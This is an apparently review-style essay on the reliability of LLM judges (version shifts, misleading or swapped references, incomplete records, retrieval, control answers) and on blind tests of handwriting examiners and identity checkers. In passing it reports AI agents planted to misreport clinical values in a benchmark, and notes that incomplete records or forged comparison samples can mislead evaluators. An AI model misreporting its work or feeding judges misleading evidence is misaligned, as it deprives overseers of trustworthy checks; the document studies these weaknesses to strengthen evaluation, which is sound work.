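Developers regularly replace a judge with a newer version, which may use the scale differently. They can calibrate the new judge with anchor cases, a fixed set of items that both versions score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested when this works. Their items were 348 research proposals derived from submissions to machine-learning conferences, for which human reviewers had already rated soundness and identified defects. They used 48 as anchors, including 12 sound proposals and 12 flawed ones.

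They distinguish three things that can go wrong, each with its own remedy.

| Change in the new judge | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The scale has shifted | More than 10% of items cross the pass mark, but their order is stable | Recalibrate on the anchors |
| The order has changed | The two versions agree less on the ranking than either does with itself on a second run | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
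| The scores no longer distinguish items | More than half the items get the same score, or sound and flawed anchors score almost alike | Withhold the new judge's scores |

A developer should check for collapsed scores first, because no conversion can restore differences that the judge's scores no longer show. A conversion that keeps scores in order also can't repair a changed ranking, for the same reason it can't change the area under the ROC curve.

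Zhang and Yang studied three replacements in most detail, and each illustrates one of these problems. When Qwen 3.6 replaced Qwen 3.5, the judge became more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, both on the anchors and on other proposals. Recalibrating on the anchors improved predictions of which proposals the new judge would put in its top 30%. The score for these predictions, which is lower when proposals are missed or wrongly included, rose from 0.777 to 0.833, where 1 is perfect.

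Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction could suit both groups. Every conversion the researchers tried predicted the new scores less accurately than the unadjusted old scores did. The anchors also gave a misleading estimate of the change. Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by 0.11 on 220 other proposals, and the smaller difference could be chance.

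Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and replacing version 3.1 with it changed 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. It still wrote a different, specific justification for each proposal, so a developer who read only the justifications would have seen nothing wrong. Its lists of defects also still helped to separate sound anchors from flawed ones. The failure depended on the task and the prompt, since rewording the prompt restored some of the variation and the same model did not give nearly all computer code the same score.

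The boundary between the first two remedies is less clear than the table suggests. Zhang and Yang treat the difference between the Qwen versions as mainly a shift in scale, but when they scored all the proposals a second time, the two versions agreed less with each other than either did with itself across the two rounds. Their own rule, taken literally, would require rescoring for Qwen too. A linear conversion fitted to all 220 proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed.

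The researchers then applied the fixed rule when GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge. The new judge was stricter but still separated sound from flawed anchors well. Its scores moved 12.5% of the anchors across the pass mark, so the rule called for recalibration. The two versions disagreed on 33% of proposals in the larger set, and recalibration reduced this to 19%. The diagnosis was useful, but the anchor results were again a poor guide to the size of the change, this time understating it.

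Recalibration makes a new judge's scores comparable with the old judge's, but the old scores weren't necessarily better. Both Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 separated sound anchors from flawed ones more clearly than their predecessors did. A developer with labelled anchors can see this difference and may prefer to rescore everything with the better judge.

Someone with no authentic examples can still run most of the checks. They can see without labels that a judge gives nearly every item the same score, or that two versions of a judge rank the items differently, but they need labels to find out which version is right. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* compared five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. It checked for missing or constant scores and for favouritism towards related models, but no dental hygienist had graded the coach's responses. One judge reported invented facts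 that the other four did not, and the comparison couldn't show whether these were false alarms or real errors that the others had missed.

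## Experiments in which a reference misleads the judge

A correct reference can make a judge less accurate. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge checking news summaries for errors did fairly well when it could see the original article, but much worse when the researchers added a good summary written by a person. In other experiments, judges rejected answers that matched the reference, or trusted an incomplete record over the documents they were given. These experiments mostly test the effect of a missing or unsuitable reference, on kinds of text the judges had probably read before.

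### Seeing what the output was made from

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* used seven public datasets that already identified the errors or supplied a way to check for them. In the main comparisons, the researchers kept the judge, instructions and scoring the same and changed only the material the judge saw.

In one example, a user asked an AI system the average cost of adding a storey to a house. The system found three relevant passages but replied that they didn't settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that the first gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

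A larger experiment had the same result. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) decided which of 1,100 claims were supported by their source documents, and half were. The judges were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. They scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the documents it still scored lower than the cheapest did with them.

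A large gap is unsurprising, since the question was whether a document supported the claim. More surprisingly, the source sometimes barely helped. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. In translations from English into German and Russian, judges found 7 to 11 percentage points fewer of the marked errors when they saw the English text.

The missing material mattered more when an AI system acted on the judge's complaints. In one test, two models' answers met 84% of requirements such as length limits. After the models revised using complaints from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, the figure fell to 70%. When the researchers told the models to revise without giving them feedback, it rose to 87%. Few developers would hide the whole task from a judge, but hiding only the specific requirements did nearly as much harm. On factual questions,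 using complaints from a judge that lacked only the background material was not clearly more harmful than revising without feedback.

### A good summary that makes the judge worse

The news experiment used 310 summaries containing 632 sentences, about half of them with errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the sentences using four different sets of material.

| Shown with the summary | Sentences with errors flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
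|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| A human-written summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and the human-written summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

When the judge had nothing to compare against, 54% of the sentences it flagged contained errors. Giving it the article raised this share, called precision, to 74%. Adding the human-written summary lowered precision to 58%, removing 82% of the gain.

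This is probably because a summary leaves out most of the article. If a sentence correctly reports something that the human writer omitted, the reference doesn't support it, and the judge flags it. The judge could have checked the article, but the researchers suspect that it relied on the easier comparison between two short texts. They didn't test this explanation.

By the formulas for d′ and the criterion, the reference reduced the judge's discrimination from about 1.5 to 1.0 and made the judge much stricter, raising its criterion from about 0.25 to 1.0. Calibration could reverse the change in strictness, but even with a neutral pass mark, the judge's balanced accuracy would be about 0.69 when given both texts, lower than it achieved with the article alone.

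Two repeat runs gave almost the same results, but the experiment covers only one judge and one collection of summaries. A small language model matched each complaint to a sentence, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

### One acceptable answer or many

But references helped the same judge on 500 factual questions that each had one correct answer. It scored 0.645 with only the question and the proposed answer, 0.852 with a passage of background knowledge added, and 0.919 with the correct answer in place of the passage.

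Part of the reference's advantage over the passage is almost automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to recognise. Wrong answers are a fairer test. The judge caught 88% of them with the reference and 85% with the passage.

From these two results, the researchers propose that a reference helps the judge when it gives the only acceptable answer, but makes its judgments worse when it is just one of many acceptable outputs.

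The rule is probably too broad. Shi and colleagues found that references helped judges with open-ended requests, even though many different outputs would have been acceptable. Their judges chose between two outputs, so a bias against material missing from the reference could affect both and partly cancel, whereas the news judge had to pass or flag each sentence. Shi and colleagues' judges also had no source article that the reference could distract them from. The evidence better supports the narrower rule that a judge shouldn't treat something as an error just because an example of a good output leaves it out.

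*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* was written by researchers at a company, Hosho, and most of their quantitative predictions failed. Before the runs, they wrote 83 testable clauses based on a theory of control systems. They tested 81, of which 32 met their target and 50 went in the predicted direction. Both predictions about references and news summaries succeeded, but the researchers made them after seeing the judge's results with the article and with nothing to consult. They added the test of references on factual questions later, without a prediction.

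Hiding the question from the judge raised its balanced accuracy on those factual questions from 0.645 to 0.790, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. The judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. The researchers think the question led the judge to form its own answer, which it then used as a reference. The prompts also differed in wording, so this is uncertain.

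### References the judge doesn't accept

A judge's own answer can also compete with a reference it has been told to use. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this on questions from four public collections. They replaced each correct reference answer with either a random one of the same type or a plausible mistake written by GPT-5. For example, when the question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. They kept only swaps that conflicted with what the judges had learned in training.

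They also wrote one sentence giving the original answer and one giving the new answer. A judge had to accept whichever sentence matched the reference and reject the other, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the results for science questions with random swaps.

| Judge | Accuracy with the true reference | Accuracy with the swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
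| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges failed in different ways. GPT-4o rejected nearly everything, accepting only 14% of the sentences that matched the swapped reference. Llama 3.3 also rejected most matching sentences, but it accepted more than half of the sentences that gave the true answer, so it did worse than chance.

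Several results suggest that the judges were relying on what they had learned in training. Plausible swaps did less harm than random ones, and swapping in a famous person's name did more harm than swapping in an obscure one. Swaps also did less harm on questions about fast-changing facts, where a model has less reason to be confident, than on questions about facts that never change. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own mistaken answer as the reference, the judge graded about as accurately as it did with the true answer. The true answer contradicted the judge's own in those cases, so disagreement alone doesn't seem to make a judge ignore a reference, and the judge may also have to be confident in its answer.

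Prompting helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss on the science questions from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points, though it reduced the harm from plausible swaps. The researchers read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and the judge had relied on its own knowledge in all of them.

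Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable models have the same weakness. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones. But GPT-5, which is no longer a new model, lost less than three points in every test, and the reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B lost much less than the ordinary version.

It is also debatable whether the judges were wrong. The experiment counts a judge as wrong if it denies that Bing Russell is Mowgli's enemy, because the instructions made the reference the standard. In *No Free Labels*, the standard was the truth, so judges were right to overrule a wrong reference. Overruling is a problem when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. The results for fast-changing facts are somewhat reassuring, since judges followed the reference most readily on questions where their knowledge was most likely to be old.

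### Records the judge trusts too much

Newer judges can make the opposite mistake. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice when an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. They used the numbered documents that define internet standards, whose publisher records every replacement.

The judge saw a question about which document specified something on a certain date, and an answer that cited the old document. It also saw the title, date and abstract of both the old and the new document, but no statement that one had replaced the other. In some tests it also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half of the 48 replacements from one version of this record, so that version wrongly listed those 24 old documents as still in force.

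| Judge | Errors caught from the documents alone | With the incomplete record | With the incomplete record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

A simple program that looked up each document in the incomplete record would have caught none of these errors. Developers add a judge to catch what such a program misses, but here the record made every judge miss errors that it could find without the record. The researchers repeated the test with a different random half of the record missing, and every judge again caught fewer errors than it did without the record.

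Even a true record could mislead the judges. When the line contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded, Gemini caught 6 of the 24 errors and Gemma caught none. The reply format partly explains why Gemini reported so few errors. When the researchers let judges report a conflict between the record and the other evidence, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, but the other judges seldom or never did.

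With a complete record, the judges caught at least 47 of the 48 errors. They also raised fewer false alarms about 48 other old documents, which a newer document had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of these without a record and none with one.

When warned that the record might omit replacements, three of the four judges recovered most of the catches they had lost, but GPT-5.5 went back to eight false alarms and Gemini to six. The record was correct about all 48 of those documents, so the judges seem to have largely stopped using it instead of weighing it against the texts.

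Shah and colleagues don't know why the judges deferred to the record. The judges may have been less sure of their own view than those in Lee and colleagues' swapped-reference experiment, where the references contradicted facts the judges knew well. Here, the judges had to infer a replacement from the similarity of two abstracts. If low confidence made them defer, an evaluator that has never seen a genuine example would be especially easy to mislead, for instance with a forged comparison sample.

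### Retrieved passages and examples

When nobody has written a reference, a program can search for useful material. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judges first tried to grade factual answers from their own knowledge. If uncertain, they searched the web and tried again, and if still uncertain, they left the case to a person. Searching let the judges decide many more cases while keeping their error rate under control.

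Irrelevant material can do harm, so searching only in cases of doubt seems sensible. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, researchers gave a judge the source for a different answer, of the same length and from the same kind of task. The judge made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source and 7.5 when it had the right one. These numbers are high partly because they include every complaint from three runs. The judge also found more real errors with the wrong source than with none (76% against 61%), perhaps because it complained about more of the text.

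Irrelevant documents did much less harm when the right source was there too. Adding ten of them reduced the share of errors found from 92% to 87%. With only the three sentences from the right source closest to each claim, which made up 11% of its text, the judge found 98% as many errors as with the full source, though it made slightly more false complaints. It therefore matters most that a retrieval program finds the right passage, even if it also returns some irrelevant ones.

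Web search doesn't always find the right reference. *CaseFacts* (2026) tested a language model on claims about Supreme Court decisions. Letting the model search the web made little difference to its verdicts and lowered its score for finding the right supporting cases from 0.232 to 0.212. The search sometimes returned loosely related cases. It also returned cases outside the benchmark's list of 3,299, which the scoring penalised, so the evidence may have worsened a little less than the score suggests.

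Relevant extra material doesn't always help a judge. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in the work of AI agents that used patients' health records. Judges that saw only an agent's final answer couldn't detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. They were much better at telling faulty runs from correct ones when they were shown what the record system had returned. Showing them the agent's reasoning didn't improve their judgments overall, and it made them less likely to notice that the agent had misreported a clinical value. Cai and colleagues' judges also missed more errors when an answer came with an explanation.

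A program can also retrieve outputs that people have already graded, to show a judge how to apply a standard. How much this helps seems to depend on how closely the examples match the case. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025), the researchers added one example on which human raters agreed for each possible verdict. This barely improved the judges' agreement with people, except in a few cases such as the fluency of summaries.

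Examples that closely match the output being judged look more promising. The exam-grading system in *Ensemble ToT of LLMs and Its Application to Automatic Grading System* (2025) retrieves three similar graded answers, from the same question when possible, because an earlier study found that well-chosen examples considerably improved grading. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites a study that compared seven ways to choose examples for a model judging whether documents were relevant to a search. That study recommended using many examples, all from the same search, but it tested only one small Llama model. Close matches are hardest to find for new kinds of output, which is also where evaluators most need them.

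### Control answers

A developer can test whether a judge uses its reference by submitting answers whose correct grade is known. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) did this in *GPBAM* with 81 practice cases from a German law course. Each case described a dispute and came with a model solution, which was about 7,000 words long on average. Three language models graded essays against the model solution, and the median score counted.

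For each case, the researchers also submitted three control answers. The case's own model solution scored 100 out of 100 every time. The model solution to a different case scored 0, although it was expert legal writing in the right format. An answer that only repeated the facts of the case also scored 0.

These results rule out some crude faults. A judge that rewarded professional style would have given marks to the solution from the other case, and one that rewarded staying on topic would have given marks to the repeated facts. But the results don't prove that the judges used the reference properly, because a judge without the model solution could also have noticed that an essay discussed the wrong dispute. Zubaer and colleagues acknowledge that these are easy cases, which show that the judges' scores are accurate at the ends of the scale but not in between.

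Controls from the other experiments test for less obvious faults.

| Control | Correct verdict | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that matches a deliberately swapped reference | Accept | The judge grades from its own knowledge |
| An old document, cited for a date before its replacement | Accept | The judge flags anything old |
| An old document that a newer one updated but didn't replace | Accept | The judge flags anything with a newer relative |

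In a pilot by Shah and colleagues, the second of these controls exposed a failure in one open model, which flagged almost every citation of an old document, whatever the date in the question. Counting only the errors it caught would have made the model look excellent.

The law benchmark probably needs a harder control too. No person has graded its essays, but Zubaer and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, regrade 21 of them. It ranked the essays in much the same order as the panel (a correlation of 0.85), but their scores differed more on essays the panel rated highly. Its comments suggest the panel was too forgiving of invented statutes and reversed conclusions. A model solution with one invented statute or reversed conclusion would test this directly, because the case, the style and nearly all of the wording would still be right.

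## Blind tests of document examiners and identity checkers

Handwriting examiners seldom attribute writing to the wrong person when they have samples of that person's writing to compare it with. Identity checkers, who compare faces with ID photographs, do no better than members of the public. Both groups are more likely to accept an impostor when impostors are rare. These results come from blind tests, in which only the researchers know which pairs match.

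These tests show the effects of having more reference material, of training and experience, and of changing the share of false items. Everyone tested had a reference, so the results don't show how well people would do without one.

### What an examiner needs from known writing

In a typical case, an examiner compares a threatening note (the questioned writing) with some letters by a suspect (the known writing). SWGDOC (2013), a working group of American document examiners, set out the procedure in a standard that ASB's *Standard for Examination of Handwritten Items* (2022) has replaced.

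A document examiner comparing a note with letters first studies the two separately. She asks for originals and looks for signs of disguise. She separates hand printing from joined-up writing, because she can compare only writing of the same type. In an example from NIST's *Forensic Handwriting Examination and Human Factors*, an examiner has a hold-up note and two known samples, but only one is of the same type as the note.

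She then works out how much the suspect's writing normally varies. A picture published by NIST, the American standards institute, shows nine ways one writer forms a capital E, and a short letter might contain only two of them. Finally, she compares the note and the letters side by side. A difference is strong evidence that the suspect didn't write the note only if it falls outside his normal range and has no other reasonable explanation, such as an injured hand.

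*Collecting Known Handwriting Specimens*, by the American Society of Questioned Document Examiners, explains what makes handwriting samples from a known writer useful for comparison. The samples should contain the same letters and letter combinations as the questioned writing and be written in similar conditions. For graffiti, the society suggests taping butcher paper to a wall and asking the suspect to write on it. The samples should also date from within two or three years of the questioned writing, or from both before and after it. Everyday documents best show a person's natural habits, while samples written on request can repeat the questioned text word for word but may look less natural.

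Ruling out a writer takes more handwriting samples than identifying one. A suspect may sometimes write the letter g the way it appears in a questioned note, even if none of his samples show that form. According to the American Society of Questioned Document Examiners (ASQDE), a handful of samples can't reliably show whether he does.

The examiner usually does not know first-hand where the known samples came from. The person who submits them vouches for their source, and the examiner checks only whether they look like the work of one writer. Samples all made by one forger could pass this check, and forged comparison documents helped the fake Hitler diaries pass as genuine.

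If nobody can supply comparable known writing, SWGDOC tells the examiner to stop and report that none was available. The examiner can still compare several questioned documents with one another, which may show that one person wrote them all, but not who. In the experiments with reference answers, most of the model judges had to give a verdict whether or not they were shown one.

### Eighty-six examiners and 180 sets of writing

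Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test, reported in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*. They recruited 86 practising examiners and prepared 180 sets of writing. Each set had one questioned sample and one to five samples by a single known writer. The known writer had also written the questioned sample in 78 sets, and someone else had written it in the other 102.

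The researchers assigned each examiner 100 comparisons over about ten months, without revealing how many matched. The examiners worked from digital images, and the sets included no signatures and, as far as the researchers knew, no disguised writing. To make the non-matching sets hard, the researchers chose writers whose handwriting looked alike to a layperson, then dropped the pairs that examiners on their own team found easy.

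| Examiner's verdict | Matching sets | Non-matching sets |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the known writer | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably written by the known writer | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written by the known writer | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Not written by the known writer | 1.1% | 29.6% |

If the first two verdicts count as accepting the match, the examiners had a d′ of about 2.6. The five verdicts give four points on an ROC curve, and the area under the straight lines joining those points is about 0.94. Individual examiners probably discriminated a little better, because the table pools people with different decision thresholds.

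The examiners identified writers much more readily than they ruled them out. A majority chose "written" for 45 of the 78 matching sets, but a majority chose "not written" for only 2 of the 102 non-matching sets.

Eight examiners made 61 of the 114 wrong "written" verdicts. Ten of the non-matching sets paired the writing of twins, and examiners wrongly chose "written" for 8.7% of these comparisons, compared with 2.5% for the other non-matching sets. On the hardest pair of twins, 32 of 48 examiners chose "written" or "probably written", and only 11 favored the correct conclusion. Including repeat attempts, examiners made 23 wrong "written" verdicts on this pair and rated 19 of those comparisons easy or very easy.

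Such cases limit the value of a second opinion, which usually works well. When one examiner had wrongly chosen "written", a second examiner who judged the same set independently chose "written" only 7.9% of the time and "probably written" another 11.7%. But some errors come from the material itself, and careful people are likely to share them. Examiners judged a smaller group of sets twice. They made 20 wrong "written" verdicts the first time and repeated eight of them, seven on twins' handwriting.

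Training affected how often examiners gave a definite verdict. Sixty-three of the examiners had at least two years of supervised training and had not testified in court before finishing it. The other 23 had less training, had taught themselves or had testified early. This second group gave a definite verdict 60% of the time, compared with 35% for the first, and so gave both correct and incorrect definite verdicts more often.

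The published figures imply that the fully trained group chose "written" for about 49% of matching sets and 1.9% of non-matching ones, and the other group for about 66% and 5.9%. Both pairs give a d′ of about 2.0, so the fully trained examiners seem mainly to have demanded stronger evidence before choosing "written". The comparison can't prove that training caused this difference, since the groups may have differed in other ways. Hicklin and colleagues found no clear link between accuracy and either experience or how often someone examined handwriting.

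### More known writing, or the same words

Hicklin and colleagues also varied the reference material. They made 32 pairs of sets in which the two sets differed in only one respect, such as the number of known samples, and gave each version to half the examiners.

In one comparison, the questioned sample was about 130 words long and the known samples had different content. Examiners who saw five pages of known writing, each about half full, recognised the writer more often than those who saw one page, and fewer reached no conclusion. In another comparison, the questioned sample was about 45 words long and the examiners had three pages of known writing. When the known writing included the same text as the questioned sample, more examiners correctly chose "written", and fewer reached no conclusion or wrongly ruled the writer out.

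Both gains were on matching sets, and most of the other comparisons showed no significant difference. Across all the sets, using the same text helped examiners with non-matching writing only when the questioned sample was just an address.

The society's advice on collecting samples suggests one reason. An extra page can show that the suspect does sometimes write an odd-looking g, which removes a reason to doubt a true match. But five pages may still be too few to show that he never writes it that way.

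The test was also too small to detect even a halving of false acceptances. Each version of a set received about 37 verdicts, and at the overall rate of 3.1%, only about one verdict on a non-matching set would be a wrong "written". In the simple banknote model, going from one reference to five raises d′ from 71% to 91% of its maximum. The experiment is compatible with a gain of that kind, but it can't confirm that extra references help anyone reject a false item.

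### How many errors to count

In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) objected to the 3.1% figure and calculated the false acceptance rate in three other ways.

| Errors counted | Verdicts included | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong "written" | All on non-matching sets | 3.1% |
| Wrong "written" | All except "no conclusion" | 3.6% |
| Wrong "written" or "probably written" | All except "no conclusion" | 8.2% (corrected: 9.3%) |
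| Wrong "written" or "probably written" | The same, from examiners who judged every assigned set | 9.1% |

Kukucka argued that an inconclusive answer isn't a judgement, so counting it makes examiners look more accurate than they are. He also argued that jurors give "probably" about as much weight as a definite conclusion, so a wrong "probably written" does just as much harm. He objected, too, that many examiners had declined some of the comparisons, which they couldn't do in real cases.

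In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered that they had already published the alternative rates in an appendix, which gives the correct figure of 9.3% instead of Kukucka's 8.2%. They denied that the studies he cited support his claim about jurors. They also said examiners couldn't choose which comparisons to complete, because the researchers controlled the order and kept the difficulty even throughout. In their view, no single error rate can describe the results.

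The reply is convincing on the unfinished comparisons. If 9.1% is right for the examiners who judged every set, their rate was close to the whole group's 9.3%, so dropping out hardly affected the result. But Kukucka is right that 3.1% would mislead a reader who took it for the chance that an examiner points to the wrong person. When examiners leaned either way on a non-matching set, about one verdict in eleven leaned towards the wrong person.

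A court may care more about how often a "written" verdict is right. In this study, where about 44% of the comparisons were true matches, it was right 93.1% of the time. If the examiners behaved the same way but only 10% of the comparisons were true matches, that figure would fall to 66%. If 90% were true matches, it would rise to 99%.

### What skill adds to the same references

In *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners* (2001), Kam and colleagues asked professional examiners and laypeople to compare six known signatures by one writer with six unknown ones. Participants did not know how many of the unknown signatures were genuine.

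| | Examiners | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | 0.49% | 6.47% |
| False rejection | 7.05% | 26.1% |

Assuming nobody declined to answer, the examiners had a d′ of about 4.1 and the laypeople about 2.2. The criterion was similar, at about 0.56 for the examiners and 0.44 for the laypeople, so the examiners were much better at telling signatures apart but hardly any stricter. The researchers tried three ways of paying the laypeople for good results and found no significant difference between the payment schemes, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the gap between examiners and laypeople.

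Examiners may well have declined more often. *A comparative review of error rates in forensic handwriting examination* (Crot and Marquis, 2024) found that experts gave inconclusive answers 22% of the time on average, and laypeople 8%. If both groups had given inconclusive answers at those rates for the genuine signatures here, and those answers counted as refusals to accept, d′ would still be about 3.1 for the examiners and 1.9 for the laypeople. Across the studies in the review, experts erred in 2.6% of their answers on average, and laypeople in 20.2%.

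Both groups had the same six genuine signatures for comparison, so the gap between their results measures what professional skill adds to a reference. The laypeople also did far better than chance, but nobody tested them without the genuine signatures, so it is unclear how much the signatures helped them.

*Simulation Detection in Handwritten Documents by Forensic Document Examiners* (2015) reports a later test with longer texts. Nineteen examiners and 26 laypeople each received six documents known to be by one person and two questioned documents, each written either by that person or by someone imitating their handwriting. The examiners made fewer errors than the laypeople and never called a genuine document an imitation. The two groups differed significantly in their responses to genuine documents. As with the signatures, part of the examiners' skill seems to be recognising how much a genuine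 writer's handwriting varies.

Expertise helps less when the writing contains little to compare. *How signature complexity affects expert and lay ability* (2024) tested 45 examiners from nine countries and 101 novices on nine signature comparisons. The examiners' d′ works out at about 1.0 for simple signatures, 2.5 for moderately complex ones and 1.8 for the most complex. They outperformed the novices on the two more complex kinds but not on simple signatures. A signature that is little more than a wavy line is easy to copy and gives an expert few features to use. The examiners also recognised only 11% of disguised signatures, which people write by deliberately altering their own.

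Inconclusive answers can make examiners look better or worse than they are. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* illustrates this with results from *Forensic Document Examiners' Skill in Distinguishing Between Natural and Disguised Handwriting Behaviors* (Bird, Found and Rogers, 2010). The examiners were right on 73% of trials, wrong on 4% and undecided on 23%. The laypeople were right on 80%, wrong on 12% and undecided on 8%. The examiners therefore look worse than the laypeople when scored by correct answers, but better when scored by errors.

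If everyone had tossed a coin instead of answering "inconclusive", both groups would have been right about 84% of the time. Bird and colleagues concluded that part of an examiner's expertise is knowing when there is too little information to decide. The guide objects that a researcher could get a similar result by telling novices to answer only when extremely confident. The figures therefore don't show that examiners were better than novices at telling disguised writing from natural writing. The examiners may only have been more cautious, which is still valuable where a wrong verdict could send someone to prison.

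### Knowing how common a feature is

Reference samples show an examiner how one person writes. To calculate a likelihood ratio, she also needs to know how common a feature is in other people's writing. *What do the experts know?* (Martire, Growns and Navarro, 2018) tested this knowledge directly.

Researchers used a government-funded survey of American handwriting just before its public release, so nobody could look up the answers. They showed 77 novices and 18 handwriting experts who did court work pictures of 60 features, such as a printed z made with two strokes. Participants estimated what percentage of American adults wrote with each one.

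The experts' estimates were wrong by 21 percentage points on average, and the novices' by 26. Always answering 50% would have given an average error of 25 points. American experts did slightly better than experts from elsewhere (20 points against 22), but American novices did worse than foreign ones (28 against 24), so they evidently hadn't learned how common the features of American handwriting were from living around it.

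An error of this size can matter a lot when a feature is rare. Suppose a suspect always writes z with two strokes, the writer of a note does too, and 5% of people share the habit. The feature is then 20 times as likely to appear if the suspect wrote the note as if a random person did. An examiner who thought 26% of people shared the habit would put that figure at less than four.

The best individual was wrong by 18.5 points on average. Taking the middle estimate from all the experts reduced the error to 16.1 points, and a statistical model that gave more weight to consistent people reduced it to 14.9, partly by correcting a shared tendency to place very rare and very common features too near the middle. Adding the novices to the model reduced the error slightly further, to 14.7 points.

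These poor estimates are hard to reconcile with the examiners' good results in the blind tests. Perhaps examiners can sense what is unusual but can't turn it into a percentage. They rarely need to, since 76 of the 86 examiners in the large handwriting test never reported likelihood ratios or other probabilities. Or they may rely mostly on how much the known writer's handwriting varies, which they can see in the reference samples. Nobody has tested the same examiners on both tasks, so both explanations are tentative. Martire and colleagues advise courts to be cautious about accepting likelihood ratios based on an examiner's experience.

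### When impostors are rare

A border officer has seen many thousands of genuine travellers and perhaps never knowingly seen an impostor. This is the reverse of the problem facing an evaluator who has never seen an authentic example. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, tested how such an imbalance affects judgement.

Each participant decided whether the two images in each of 100 pairs showed the same person. One image was on an identity document, and the other was a photograph or short video taken at least six months earlier or later. Depending on the group, 10, 50 or 90 of the pairs showed two different people. The researchers blurred or standardised the rest of the document, so the task was to match faces, not to spot a forged passport.

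The three experiments included 78, 704 and 1,462 people. Some were members of the public, and the others said they had checked identity documents at work for at least a year, as police officers, security guards, border officers, bartenders or bouncers.

People were more likely to accept an impostor when impostors were rare, and to reject a genuine pair when genuine pairs were rare. Most of the change was in the criterion. On the 0-to-1 scale that Gupta and Tanwisuth used for their standing instructions, the proportion of impostors had an effect of 0.19 to 0.33 on the criterion and 0.01 to 0.16 on discrimination.

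Discrimination was generally best when half the pairs were impostors. Part of this difference may come from the scoring. A perfect record on one kind of pair would give an infinite d′, so the researchers replaced perfect rates with lower ones. Under the rule they describe, someone who caught all ten impostors received a rate of 80%, while someone who caught nine kept 90%. With 50 impostors, the same rule would reduce a perfect rate only to 96%. The shift in the criterion is much larger and harder to attribute to scoring.

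Professional experience made no reliable difference. Bouncers and bartenders, who probably see more fake IDs than border officers, showed the same shift. Neither years in the job nor days of training predicted how many impostors a professional accepted. Years in the job were also a poor guide to accuracy in the handwriting test. A checker who accepts an impostor usually doesn't find out, so she learns little from ordinary practice.

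Yet feedback didn't solve the problem. Some participants learned after each decision whether they had accepted a fake or rejected a genuine ID, and others had to look at the pair again. When one kind of pair was rare, feedback tended to make the shift larger. Milička and colleagues found that feedback helps people recognise AI-written text, but an AI wrote half of their passages. Feedback on mostly genuine items also teaches people that fakes are rare. According to Weatherford and colleagues, earlier experiments tried warnings, extra time to reconsider and bursts of trials with many impostors, but people still accepted too many fakes.

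Accepting more readily isn't always a mistake. Suppose a checker has a d′ of 2 and 10% of travellers are impostors. With a neutral pass mark, she is right 84% of the time. A more lenient pass mark can raise her accuracy to 93%, the highest possible, but it lets through 54% of the impostors. It is the best choice only if stopping an honest traveller is as bad as admitting an impostor. If admitting an impostor is nine times as bad, the neutral pass mark is best.

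Most of a strong AI model's answers are right, so someone grading them faces a similar imbalance. If graders respond as the identity checkers did, they will accept a larger share of the wrong answers as the model improves, even if its mistakes are no harder to spot. None of the experiments described here tested this, and judging an answer differs from matching a face.

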